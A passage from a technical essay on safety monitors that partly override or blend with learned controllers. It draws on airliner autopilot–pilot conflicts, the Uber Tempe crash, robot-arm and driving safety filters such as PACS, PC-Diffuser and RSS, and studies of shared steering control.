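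Independent limits also exclude a larger share of the allowed actions as the number of components grows. If the components share one limit of this form, the largest cube inside the sphere keeps 37% of the volume with three components and 0.4% with ten. A robot's joints don't all share one limit, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that independent limits suit machines with few components or with weak links between them.

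In the lane-change example, the remedy leaves the learned policy no choice between the two safe plans. They are at opposite corners of the table, and no product set can contain both without also containing the two collisions. The monitor would therefore have to rule out either the lane change or staying behind the truck, which would decide the whole plan.

### Pilot against autopilot

The clearest real cases of one controller keeping part of a control system while another uses the rest toward a different goal come from airliners. The *stabilizer* is the large horizontal surface on the tail, and the *elevators* are hinged panels along its rear edge. Both can raise or lower the nose, and pilots use the elevators for quick changes. The stabilizer pivots more slowly to *trim* the aircraft, which means setting it to hold its attitude without the pilot constantly pressing on the controls.

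On the Airbus A300-600, a pilot who pushed or pulled hard enough on the control wheel could take the elevators from the autopilot. If the autopilot was landing the aircraft or flying a *go-around* (abandoning a landing and climbing away), it stayed on during the override and kept moving the stabilizer. According to *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, the autopilot then used the stabilizer to hold its planned flight path against the pilot. In terms of the mask, the pilot acted as the monitor, replacing the autopilot's elevator command but keeping its stabilizer command.

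The mask formula treats the kept component as a fixed value, but here it responded to the override. When a pilot pushed the nose down, the stabilizer moved nose-up, and the conflict grew the longer the push lasted. Airbus had intended the override to protect against a faulty autopilot. The operating manual, excerpted in the FAA's copy of the Japanese *Nagoya Accident Report* (2022), warns that the "risk of out of trim is real". It also told pilots not to override an autopilot that was working normally, but didn't explain how to tell whether it was.

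On February 11, 1991, an Interflug Airbus A310 was approaching Moscow when its crew began to resist the autopilot, apparently without realizing it. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1994), the autopilot moved the stabilizer against the crew's elevator commands, and the aircraft pitched up violently. The autopilot disconnected as the aircraft climbed past 1,500 feet above the ground, but the crew didn't know what position the stabilizer was in. The aircraft slowed almost to a stall at the top of the climb, and two more severe climbs followed before the crew regained control. All 109 people on board survived, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Incident Airbus A310-304 D-AOAC, Monday 11 February 1991*.

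China Airlines flight 140, an A300-600R, crashed at Nagoya on April 26, 1994, after a similar conflict. The first officer was flying the approach by hand when he accidentally triggered the go-around lever at about 1,070 feet. Engine power rose and the aircraft leveled off above its intended path. Thirteen seconds later, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots, which began to fly a go-around. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission could not establish which pilot engaged them or whether the captain knew. The first officer, on the captain's instructions, kept pushing the control wheel to get back down to the landing path.

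Over the next 19 seconds, the stabilizer moved from 5.3 degrees nose-up to its limit of 12.3, while the elevators went from 3.5 to 8.5 degrees nose-down. At first the two roughly canceled out. The aircraft flew level and then, with engine power reduced, began to descend, so the pilots' approach seemed to be working. But the stabilizer has about three times the area of the elevators and a much stronger effect for each degree it moves. Twelve seconds after the autopilots came on, its effect began to exceed that of the elevators, and the nose rose even though the first officer was still pushing.

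He switched the autopilots off 31 seconds after they came on. This gave the crew full control, but the stabilizer stayed at its limit. As with the car halfway across the lane marking, ending the mixed control did not undo the state it produced.

Then another automatic system, the aircraft's stall protection, made the situation worse. It detected the risk of a stall and raised engine power. This was also a partial override, since it replaced the pilots' thrust and left the pitch controls alone. More power normally helps prevent a stall, but on this aircraft it also pushed the nose up. With the stabilizer already fully nose-up, the pitch angle rose by 9.5 degrees within seconds. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission called the protection "incompatible" with the out-of-trim condition and listed it among the causes of the accident.

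The captain took over and pushed the wheel fully forward, then gave up on landing and added power. The nose rose to more than 52 degrees, and the aircraft stalled and fell. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

The override design was one of several causes. The Japanese investigators listed twelve contributing factors, including the position of the go-around lever, poor coordination between the pilots, and their weak understanding of the autopilot's modes. They also found that the aircraft's systems had worked as designed, so the conflict required no malfunction. The design allowed two controllers with different objectives to act on the aircraft's pitch at once, and the crew got no warning that this was happening. Airbus had originally planned a sound to accompany stabilizer movement in automatic flight, but removed it after British regulators complained that it went off too often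 during automatic landings.

Airbus had already developed a fix that turned the partial override into a full one. After the Moscow incident and similar ones in 1985 and 1989, it issued a modification in June 1993 that disconnected the autopilot during a go-around above 400 feet if a pilot applied more than 15 kilograms of force. Airbus recommended the change but did not make it mandatory, and China Airlines planned to install it when the flight computers next needed repair. None of the computers needed repair before the crash, so the modification had not been installed. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that it would have disconnected the autopilots and kept the aircraft out of its dangerous condition.

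The NTSB found that Boeing and Douglas had handled the problem differently. Their autopilots would disconnect at any altitude in response to signs of conflict, such as force on the control column or a mismatch between the elevator positions that the pilot and autopilot commanded. The agency recommended the same safeguards for Airbus, along with a clear alert whenever the stabilizer moved, because the 1993 modification still allowed the conflict below 400 feet. The timing of a full disconnection also matters, because the stabilizer has barely moved at the first firm push, but half a minute later the pilots take over an aircraft that is badly out of trim.

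### The emergency braking on Uber's test car

Engineers can also avoid conflicts between controllers by switching one of them off. Uber did this with the test car that killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system and a human operator behind the wheel. Volvo's automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but it shut off whenever Uber's system was driving.

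The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that Volvo and Uber both gave two reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misread the other's signals. Volvo also had not designed the car's brake module to prioritize one command over the other if both systems commanded braking, so nothing set the mask's entry for the brakes.

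Uber had separately restricted emergency braking by its own system. Two months after the crash, the Los Angeles Times (2018) quoted a preliminary NTSB report that said the restriction was meant "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". According to the final report, the system waited one second before responding if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. The delay let the system check for a false alarm and gave the operator time to act. If the car could still avoid the collision within those limits after that second, it braked. Otherwise, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car only gradually, even though harder braking would have softened the impact.

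In Tempe, Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her to the right. At 1.2 seconds, it found this was no longer possible and began its one-second delay. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before the crash. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Braking at 7 meters per second squared from the 1.2-second mark would have cut the impact speed to under 20 miles per hour, calculated roughly and ignoring the time brakes take to build pressure.

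Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own braking active. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. This is strong evidence that the disabled system could have saved her life, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors. In a separate track test by the British organization Thatcham Research, a standard XC90 either avoided a pedestrian dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

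These results do not show how the two systems would have behaved together. In the simulation, Volvo's brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. At that point on the night of the crash, Uber's system was planning to steer right. Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right, and in the 17 successful runs the car missed her because it slowed enough for her to get past. A car that braked and also steered right might still have hit her, because it would have moved in the direction she was walking. Volvo's simulation modeled only the braking and so doesn't rule this out, which makes the worry about running both systems at once reasonable.

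Uber's response to that worry was still poor. To avoid a possible conflict, it gave up a working emergency brake and relied on a single human operator to compensate. Uber's own system braked less hard than the car could, and in the worst emergencies it was designed not to brake hard at all. The NTSB concluded that turning off Volvo's system without replacing everything it did had removed a layer of safety and increased the risk of testing on public roads.

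The technical obstacles were also solvable. By the time Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for which system takes priority when both command emergency braking. Volvo's braking now stayed on while Uber's system drove. The rule settled which system controlled the brakes, but a priority rule for braking does not by itself adjust the steering to the new speed.

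## Corrections that keep the policy's intended path

When a monitor slows a car, it can keep the car on the path the policy planned by matching the steering to the new speed. Suppose a car traveling at 10 meters per second plans to turn into a side road 20 meters ahead, and its steering commands are timed to start the turn in 2 seconds. If a monitor halves the speed without changing that timing, the car starts turning after only 10 meters and hits the curb. A *path-consistent correction* ties the steering to the car's position instead, so the car starts its turn at the side road, 4 seconds from now. If we describe the plan as a path plus a speed, this correction is a partial override that always keeps the path.

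The main argument for correcting only the speed is that a sideways push can take an imitation-trained policy out of distribution. Braking keeps the machine in familiar positions, though it may reach them at an unfamiliar speed.

### How barrier functions push a machine off its path

Many monitors that do move a machine sideways use a *control barrier function*. This is a function $h$ of the state that is zero or positive when the machine is safe, such as the distance to an obstacle minus a margin. The monitor allows only controls that satisfy

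$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha(h)$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Take $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$. A car 10 meters outside the margin may approach the obstacle at up to 5 meters per second. At 4 meters the limit is 2 meters per second, and at the margin itself the car may not approach at all. A machine that starts in a safe state and always satisfies the condition stays safe. The usual monitor is a projection whose limits tighten as the obstacle gets nearer.

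The closest permitted control often changes direction as well as speed. Suppose a robot's gripper moves along its path at 1 meter per second, with velocity (1, 0), and an obstacle lies ahead and to the left, in the direction (0.8, 0.6). The gripper approaches the obstacle at 0.8 meters per second. If the condition allows only 0.3, the closest permitted velocity is (0.6, −0.3), so the gripper slows down and veers to the right. Braking along the path would give (0.375, 0) and keep the gripper where the policy has training data, but a projection doesn't produce this velocity because it is a larger change, 0.625 against 0.5.

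### How PACS brakes a robot arm

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, built a path-consistent safety filter called PACS for robot arms that work near people. It treats the policy's action chunk as a path and then controls how fast the robot moves along it:

1. The policy observes camera images and the robot's joint angles, and outputs a chunk of small changes to those angles. In the tests with a real robot, the diffusion policy's chunks contained 16 actions, and the robot carried out the first 6 before requesting a new chunk.
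2. PACS adds up the changes to get a series of waypoints. It then computes the fastest trajectory that passes through all of them without exceeding the robot's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).
3. Up to 1,000 times a second, PACS tests a short piece of this trajectory followed by an emergency stop along the same path. *Reachability analysis* gives every place that the robot and the person could occupy in the meantime, allowing for sensor delay, measurement errors and the fastest the person could move.
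4. If the test succeeds, the robot carries out the short piece. If it fails, the robot carries out the emergency stop from the last successful test.

Suppose a person's hand is 60 centimeters from the gripper and can move at up to 2 meters per second, and the robot needs 0.2 seconds and 10 centimeters to stop. The hand could move 40 centimeters in that time, leaving a gap of only 10 centimeters, so the test succeeds if the measurement error is less than 10 centimeters. If the hand starts 45 centimeters away, the test fails and the robot brakes.

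The robot always has a tested stop in reserve, so it is safe at every step as long as the assumed limits on the person's movement are correct. Because the tested stop follows the policy's own path, the proof also covers the action the robot executes, unlike a certificate for a separate fallback.

PACS can enforce either of two rules about contact. The stricter one requires the robot to be stopped whenever contact is possible. The other allows contact if the robot's energy is too low to hurt. For a robot that puts a fork into someone's mouth, Römer and colleagues set the limit at 0.001 joules, based on the risk to the eye.

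They also left velocity out of the policy's observations. The policy therefore receives the same joint angles whether the robot has slowed down near a person or is passing that point at full speed, so slowing down does not in itself take the policy out of distribution. In the simulated tests, however, the policy received positions from the last two time steps and could have worked out the speed from the difference.

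### What the PACS tests show

The simulations used three standard tabletop tasks, with a ball moving across the table as the obstacle. These are the success rates over 100 runs:

| Method | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller, no safety filter | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| PACS with its braking switched off | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Control barrier function | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
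| PACS one action at a time, no contact allowed | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| PACS, no contact allowed | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| PACS, gentle contact allowed | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

Römer and colleagues report that PACS beat the barrier function by 68%, which is the percentage-point gap between 0.72 and 0.04. The barrier function had to avoid all contact, so the fairer PACS score to compare is 0.69, which makes the gap 65 points. Braking made almost no difference to the average, which was 0.70 with braking switched off. But the original controller averaged 0.91, so the rest of PACS lowered the average by about 21 points even without braking. Römer and colleagues think most of the drop on the Square task came from small errors in converting gripper commands into joint angles.

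The one-action version also brakes along the path, but it plans a new trajectory for each action instead of one for the whole chunk. Its average of 0.41 is far above the barrier function's 0.04, which suggests that staying on the path matters a great deal. Both versions stay on the path, so the whole-chunk version's further rise to 0.69 must come from planning the chunk as a whole.

When a real robot sorted blocks while a person reached into the same space, it succeeded in 80% of runs with PACS and 43% with the barrier function. At 30 runs each, that is about 24 successes against 13, a difference unlikely to be chance. Without any filter, the robot succeeded in 77% of runs but broke the safety rule in every run. Across all the real-robot tasks, which included taking blocks from a person's hand and feeding a printed face, average success was 79% without PACS and 80% with it.

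Plots of the gripper's movements support the explanation more directly than the success rates do. The barrier function often pushed the gripper outside the region the demonstrations covered, and the policy then struggled to return. PACS slowed the gripper near the person and kept it inside that region.

All of these obstacles moved. A robot that stops for a person's hand can continue once the hand is gone, but one that stops for a box in its path will stay stopped forever. Römer and colleagues leave fixed obstacles to future work.

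### PC-Diffuser and fixed steering

Ku and Lyu (2026), in *PC-Diffuser*, apply the same idea to a diffusion planner for cars, but use a control barrier function to do it. Their $h$ is the distance between two vehicles minus a safety margin, with each vehicle modeled as a line segment along its length. A tracking controller converts the planned waypoints into steering and acceleration. The filter then keeps the steering and looks for the speed closest to the planned speed $v_{\text{plan}}$:

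$$v^* = \arg\min_{v \ge 0}\,(v - v_{\text{plan}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_j v \ge -\alpha(h_j) \text{ for every relevant vehicle } j$$

Here $c_j$ is the change in the distance to vehicle $j$ for each meter the car drives. This amounts to a projection with infinite weight on steering. As the car slows, the tracking controller recomputes the steering from the car's new position, so the steering stays matched to the path.

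Fixing the steering can leave a filter with no safe action, but Ku and Lyu prove a theorem that seems to rule this out. If $c_j$ is zero or positive, driving forward doesn't bring the car closer to vehicle $j$, and any speed satisfies the condition. If $c_j$ is negative, a speed of zero still satisfies it, because the left side is then zero and the right side is never positive while the car is in a safe state. A speed of zero therefore satisfies the conditions for all vehicles.

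PC-Diffuser applies this filter while the planner is still generating the trajectory. At each denoising step, the network estimates the finished trajectory. PC-Diffuser corrects that estimate, adds back the right amount of noise and passes the result to the next step. The network can then adjust the rest of the plan to fit the correction, which it couldn't do if the filter acted only on the finished plan. For example, if the correction makes the car wait for oncoming traffic, later steps can reshape the turn that follows.

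### Why stopping isn't always available

The theorem depends on the assumption that the car can choose a speed of zero. Ku and Lyu first write the problem in terms of acceleration, which they limit, but the speed version they solve has no braking limit. Suppose the car is traveling at 10 meters per second when another vehicle cuts in, leaving $h$ at 6 meters. With $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$, the filter allows at most 3 meters per second. Slowing to that speed within a 0.1-second time step would require braking at 70 meters per second squared, about nine times what tires can supply on a dry road.

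The problem is smaller when the filter has time to act. If the car approaches a stopped vehicle from far away and always obeys the condition, the deceleration it needs is no more than half its speed per second. That is 5 meters per second squared at 10 meters per second, which is feasible, and 10 meters per second squared at 20 meters per second, which isn't. A gentler $\alpha$ would fix this case by making the car brake earlier, but it wouldn't help with a vehicle that cuts in.

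PC-Diffuser's condition also uses forecasts of other vehicles' positions to calculate each distance, but its formula for how fast the distance changes includes only the car's own movement. If the car has stopped with $h$ at 6 meters and another vehicle approaches at 5 meters per second, the true rate is −5 meters per second. This is below the permitted −3, so the car breaks the condition even while stopped.

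Including the motion of other vehicles would make the filter more accurate, but the theorem would no longer hold. If a vehicle 10 meters behind the car is traveling at 25 meters per second, the car must drive at 20 or more. If a truck 6 meters ahead is traveling at 15, the car must drive at 18 or less. No speed satisfies both conditions, so the car has to move sideways. The current filter never requires the car to speed up from a safe state, because its conditions can only cap the speed. Ku and Lyu criticize PACS for relying on emergency braking, which can be dangerous in dense traffic, but a filter that can only slow the car shares much of that weakness.

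In their implementation, Ku and Lyu include *slack variables*, which let the solver break a condition for a penalty, and report how often the solver uses them. This suggests that the conditions sometimes fail, because if a suitable speed always existed, the solver would never need slack variables when the car is in a safe state.

### How PC-Diffuser performed

The main test used 68 simulated scenarios, chosen because the original planner had crashed in all of them. With PC-Diffuser, the planner crashed in 7 (10.29%). With rival safety methods, it still crashed in 74% to 89%.

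Testing only on past failures makes any change look good, since a planner that starts from random noise may avoid some crashes just by running again. The rival methods had the same advantage but gained far less from it. The rivals' percentages correspond to whole numbers of collisions out of 70 or 140 runs, not 68, so the two sets of scenarios may differ slightly, but not enough to explain the gap. PC-Diffuser also raised the planner's overall driving score on two broader benchmarks, from 0.83 to 0.88 and from 0.69 to 0.78, so the filter probably did not just replace these crashes with others.

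Ku and Lyu then removed parts of the method one at a time. Filtering only the finished plan raised the collision rate to 16.91%, which supports correcting the plan during generation. But correcting it at every step takes five times as long as running the planner alone and produces only about two plans a second, so a car traveling at 20 meters per second covers about 10 meters between plans. Replacing the tracking controller with a simpler method that ignores some limits on how cars move raised the collision rate to 21.32%.

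None of these tests let the filter change the steering. One competing method, which plans ahead with a barrier function and can change the steering, collided in 79% of cases and in one example swerved into the oncoming lane. But it also differs from PC-Diffuser in how it measures distance and when it corrects the plan, so we can't tell from this comparison how much leaving the steering unchanged helped. The missing test would run PC-Diffuser unchanged except that the filter could also adjust the steering.

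Ku and Lyu attribute the remaining collisions to simulated cars that sometimes swarm the vehicle from all directions. A filter that doesn't account for other cars' motion would also perform poorly in that situation.

### When the car should steer

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, or RSS, gives speed and sideways motion separate rules. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. It begins with the smallest safe gap between a car and the one in front:

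$$d = \max\left(0,\; v_r \rho + \tfrac{1}{2} a \rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2 b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 b_{\max}}\right)$$

The rear car travels at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at $b_{\max}$, while the rear car accelerates at $a$ for its response time $\rho$ and then brakes at only $b_{\min}$. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives sample values of 0.3 seconds for $\rho$ and 2, 4 and 8 meters per second squared for $a$, $b_{\min}$ and $b_{\max}$. With these values, the safe gap is about 34 meters if both cars travel at 20 meters per second. A similar formula gives the safe sideways distance.

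Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. A car following another in the same lane is already too close sideways, so when the gap ahead becomes too short, it must brake. Two cars driving side by side are already too close lengthwise, so if they drift toward each other, each must stop drifting, but neither has to brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no cars collide on an ordinary multi-lane road if every driver follows these rules.

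A monitor that enforces RSS therefore performs partial overrides, but it doesn't always override the same component. A filter that can change only speed can't carry out the sideways response. If a policy starts to change lanes into a neighboring car, the correct response is to abandon the planned path, because slowing along it still takes the vehicle into that lane, perhaps in front of another car.

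At any moment, the RSS rules set separate limits on forward and sideways acceleration, which would make the allowed actions a product set. The rules treat a car as a point that can accelerate freely in either direction, which leaves out the fact that braking and turning share the same grip.

RSS also covers drivers who break the rules. If another car keeps drifting closer, the threatened car must brake, move aside or do both, provided this avoids the collision without breaking the rules toward anyone else.

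At higher speeds, steering can avoid a crash that braking cannot. A car traveling at 20 meters per second toward a stopped car of the same width needs 50 meters to stop if it brakes at 4 meters per second squared. If the next lane is empty, it can instead accelerate sideways at the same rate, which moves it 2 meters across in one second. That is enough to clear the stopped car, and it travels only 20 meters forward in that time. It then needs another second to straighten out in the next lane. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, while swerving distance grows in proportion to speed, so in this example swerving needs less room above 8 meters per second. De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki reach a similar conclusion in *Safe Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Driving*, using a more realistic model of how cars turn. Their proof assumes that a car either brakes or swerves and never does both,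 so it doesn't cover a monitor that adds braking to a policy's swerve.

Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering*, describe a system that chooses which component to override based on the situation. Their test car normally steers itself while a person controls the pedals. When it predicts a collision with a pedestrian, it generates several braking and several steering maneuvers and estimates the risk of each. If a braking maneuver has the lowest risk, the system takes over the pedals; if a steering maneuver does, it changes the steering and leaves the pedals to the driver. In real-world tests, emergency steering gave the car extra chances to avoid pedestrians it detected late, but a rule that the car must stay in its lane limited the benefit.

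### Reaching a goal as well as staying safe

Avoiding each collision separately can keep a car from getting where it needs to go. In an example from the National Institute of Informatics' *A New Method for Mathematically Proving the Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* (2022), a car has to make an emergency stop on the shoulder, but traffic blocks the lanes between. Standard RSS prevents collisions, but the car never reaches the shoulder because it never finds room to change lanes. It needs to plan ahead, first speeding up to pass the other vehicles or slowing down to let them by.

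Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic*, extend RSS to prove that such plans are safe and reach their goal. They divide a scenario into stages and prove for each one a statement of the form

$$\{P\}\;\alpha\;\{Q\} : S$$

It means that if condition $P$ holds at the start and the car carries out maneuver $\alpha$, the car reaches goal $Q$ and satisfies safety condition $S$ throughout. If the goal of each stage implies the starting condition of the next, the separate proofs combine into one for the whole journey to the shoulder.

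*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes the last stage, in which the car, already on the shoulder, drives at a steady speed for a calculated time and then brakes gently. Suppose the car is traveling at 10 meters per second and the stopping place is 60 meters away. Braking at 4 meters per second squared takes 12.5 meters, so the car should hold its speed for 4.75 seconds and then brake for 2.5 seconds.

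The proof depends on the car completing each stage. If a separate monitor brakes while the car is passing its neighbor, the car may never reach the position where it can safely change lanes, even though it stays on its path and hits nothing.

The guarantee of reaching the shoulder also assumes that other vehicles keep a constant speed. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, add a second layer of protection for when this assumption fails. The car follows the goal-aware rules while the assumption holds. If another vehicle changes speed, the car falls back on standard RSS, which still prevents collisions but may not get the car to the shoulder. Eberhart and colleagues prove both guarantees.

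Goal-aware RSS requires more preparation than PACS, which takes its path from the learned policy. Engineers must work out the maneuvers for each kind of scenario in advance, and the National Institute of Informatics estimates that a complex scenario takes a few weeks.

### Choosing among a policy's own plans

A monitor can also look for a safe alternative among the plans the policy already considers reasonable. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, built a filter for policies that output several possible trajectories, each with a weight for how strongly the policy prefers it. The filter treats each plan as the center of a bell-shaped probability distribution and looks for the safe trajectory $x$ that is most probable under all of them together:

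$$\min_{x \text{ safe}} \; -\log \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, p_m(x)$$

Here $w_m$ is the weight of plan $m$, and $p_m$ is its distribution. Suppose a policy would pass an obstacle either 2 meters to the right, with weight 0.7, or 2 meters to the left, with weight 0.3, and each distribution has a standard deviation of half a meter. If a wall blocks everything more than 1.5 meters to the right, the best position on that side scores 0.34 and the left-hand plan scores 0.24, so the filter shifts the preferred plan slightly and stays on the right. If the wall blocks everything more than 1 meter to the right, the best position on that side scores only 0.08, and the filter switches to the left. Driving straight at the obstacle scores almost nothing.

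Jun and Joa tested the filter in a simulated parking lot with four parking spaces and one plan for reaching each. In half of the 100 scenarios, a wall blocked the plans the policy initially preferred. The filter parked the car in 98 scenarios when it looked one second ahead and in 99 when it looked two seconds ahead, with no collisions. A filter that followed only the preferred plan also avoided every collision, but it parked the car in none of the 50 scenarios with the wall. It stopped in front of the wall and stayed there, as PACS would in front of a box.

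The comparison favors switching, because Jun and Joa placed the wall to block the preferred plans and counted reaching any of the four spaces as a success. Where the destination matters, such a switch could take the car safely to the wrong place. The obstacles also didn't move, and the filter doesn't guarantee that following a safe trajectory now will leave another one available at the next step.

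The policy also has to offer useful alternatives. Jun and Joa created theirs by training four separate policies, one for each parking space. A single policy trained by imitation may produce four slight variations of the same plan, and a wall that blocks one probably blocks them all.

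## Blending control instead of replacing it

Blending lets two controllers act on the same component at once, and the machine carries out a weighted average of their commands. A filter that switches between whole plans, by contrast, uses only one at a time. Researchers developed most blending methods for people who share control with a machine, such as wheelchair users and operators of remote robots.

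### Linear blending

The simplest method is *linear blending*, which Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, writes as

$$u = K_h u_h + K_R u_R$$

$u_h$ is the person's command and $u_R$ is the automation's. The weights $K_h$ and $K_R$ usually add to 1 and can change from moment to moment. Replacing the person with a policy and the automation with a fallback gives the mask formula with entries between 0 and 1. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes linear blending as still one of the most widely used ways to combine a person's commands with a machine's.

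The standard failure of blended control involves an obstacle with room on both sides. If the person steers to pass 1.5 meters to the left, the automation steers to pass 1.5 meters to the right, and the two commands have equal weight, they cancel out and the car drives into the obstacle.

Unequal weights help only if they are extreme. With a weight of $K$ on the automation, the car passes $3K - 1.5$ meters to the right of the obstacle's center. If the car needs 1.2 meters of clearance, $K$ must be at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. A smooth handover passes through the unsafe weights in between, so it has to finish well before the car reaches the obstacle.

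*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) found this failure by searching automatically for simulated situations in which a robot arm with shared control does badly. Collisions occurred even when the simulated person was nearly perfect. Both inputs avoided the obstacle, but sometimes on opposite sides.

Blending and partial overrides fail in different situations. Averaging a swerve with hard braking stays within the friction circle, but taking the steering from one and the braking from the other can exceed it. In the obstacle example, averaging the steering fails, but taking it entirely from either controller works. Neither method works in the lane-change example. An equal blend of the two safe plans leaves the controlled car straddling the lane marking at a steady 20 meters per second, and the faster car reaches it after 4 seconds.

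Designers often add a safeguard that overrides the person when the person's command is unsafe. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) notes that the automation's weight must then be far larger than the person's, so the blend becomes close to a takeover. The safeguard also doesn't keep the blended command from hitting an obstacle when both original commands are safe on their own.

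Trautman describes how such a safeguard can backfire. A robot's operator hears that an elevator is coming and sends the robot straight through a waiting crowd, expecting the crowd to clear. The safeguard rejects the command because people are in the way, and steers the robot to the side of the hallway. The robot then gets caught between the elevator and the people boarding it.

Trautman's alternative selects the most probable combination of several possible futures for the person, the robot and their surroundings. Like Jun and Joa's filter, it can pick one side of an obstacle instead of averaging the two. Trautman proves this choice is optimal, but only relative to a probability model that engineers have to approximate. The 2016 comparisons with linear blending are thought experiments, so they show how the method could help but don't measure how often it would.

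### Sharing a steering wheel by force

In *haptic shared control*, the person and the automation both apply force to the same control, and its position directs the machine. Abbink, Mulder and Boer argue in *Haptic shared control* (2011) that this suits driving well because the driver can feel what the automation is doing and overpower it. Lane centering that stays on while the driver steers can work this way.

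Designers often make the automation act like a spring that pulls the wheel toward a recommended angle, $\theta_a$. If we model the driver's arms as a second spring that pulls toward the driver's preferred angle, $\theta_d$, and ignore friction and the wheel's own centering force, the wheel settles at

$$\theta = \frac{k_a \theta_a + k_d \theta_d}{k_a + k_d}$$

where $k_a$ and $k_d$ are the stiffnesses of the two springs. This is linear blending with weights that depend on stiffness. Say the automation recommends 10 degrees, the driver wants 0, and $k_a$ is 1. A driver who tenses up, with a stiffness of 3, holds the wheel at 2.5 degrees. One who relaxes to a stiffness of 0.25 lets it turn to 8.

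The driver can therefore change the weights at any moment. Abbink and colleagues explain that people can resist the force, ignore it or give way to it, partly by reflex. If the driver and the automation choose opposite sides of an obstacle, the wheel may stay in the middle, but the driver feels a steady pull and can push harder or give in.

Stiffer automation keeps the car closer to the recommended path but is harder to overrule when it is wrong. According to Abbink and colleagues, most designers seem to have set the stiffness by trial and error. In one set of simulator experiments they review, a motorized wheel improved lane following by at least 30% and reduced the demand on drivers' vision by about 29%.

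### When the support disappears

A later simulator experiment tested what happens when steering support suddenly stops. Thirty-two people drove the same winding 12-kilometer road five times, at a fixed speed of 100 kilometers per hour and with a different kind of support each time. On some drives, the wheel pulled constantly toward the center of the lane. On others, it pulled only when the car was about to drift more than half a meter off center. Near the end of each drive, the support cut out without warning just before a curve. The table compares that curve with an identical one near the start.

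| Steering support | Average distance from lane center | Largest distance in the early curve | Largest distance after support cut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 m | 0.44 m | 0.46 m |
| Only beyond half a meter | 0.21 m | 0.42 m | 0.46 m |
| Constant | 0.16 m | 0.34 m | 0.56 m |
| Constant, twice as strong | 0.14 m | 0.27 m | 0.68 m |

Drivers steered best with the strongest support but worst after it cut out, when they strayed about 50% farther than on the drive with no support. The ordinary constant support showed the same pattern, but the difference from unsupported driving was small enough to be due to chance. Drivers recovered quickly in both cases.

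Support that came on only when needed caused no such problem. It was active for less than 3% of the time, so most drivers couldn't have noticed when it stopped. They still liked it less, rating it about 0 on a satisfaction scale from −2 to 2, against 0.65 for ordinary constant support. Some found its on-off behavior annoying and hard to interpret. (A fifth version, which kept pulling until the car was nearly centered, got a rating of 0.22.)

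Relying on the strongest support made sense while it worked. A driver who let go of the wheel would have averaged 0.16 meters from the center, closer than the average driver with no support. Some drivers did nearly let go, while others steered against the support.

Each drive lasted about seven minutes on an empty road, so the experiment can't show whether months of use would make the problem better or worse. Abbink and colleagues had already noted how little evidence there was on long-term effects such as overreliance and loss of skill.

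### Which benefits depend on touch

A software policy misses several of these benefits because it can't feel the steering wheel. A driver can feel a disagreement before the car has moved far off course, while still watching the road. A policy gets no such signal unless engineers add the monitor's correction to its observations and train it to respond. A driver can also resist a correction by tensing their arms. Because the monitor alone sets the weights, a policy can counter a correction only by proposing a more extreme action.

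A policy's position under a blending monitor is closer to what Abbink and colleagues call *mixed-input* shared control, in which the automation adds its own commands to the person's before they reach the vehicle. They warn that people then find it hard to tell what the automation is contributing and when to disagree. The vehicle also seems to handle differently from one moment to the next. The policy faces the same difficulty, because a steering command of 0.5 can turn the car by different amounts depending on the monitor's current weight.

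The averaging works without touch. A monitor can still pull a car gently toward the center of its lane, and changing the weights gradually still prevents sudden jumps in the controls. Any learner can also come to depend on help that later disappears, whether or not touch is involved.

### The human-centered safety filter

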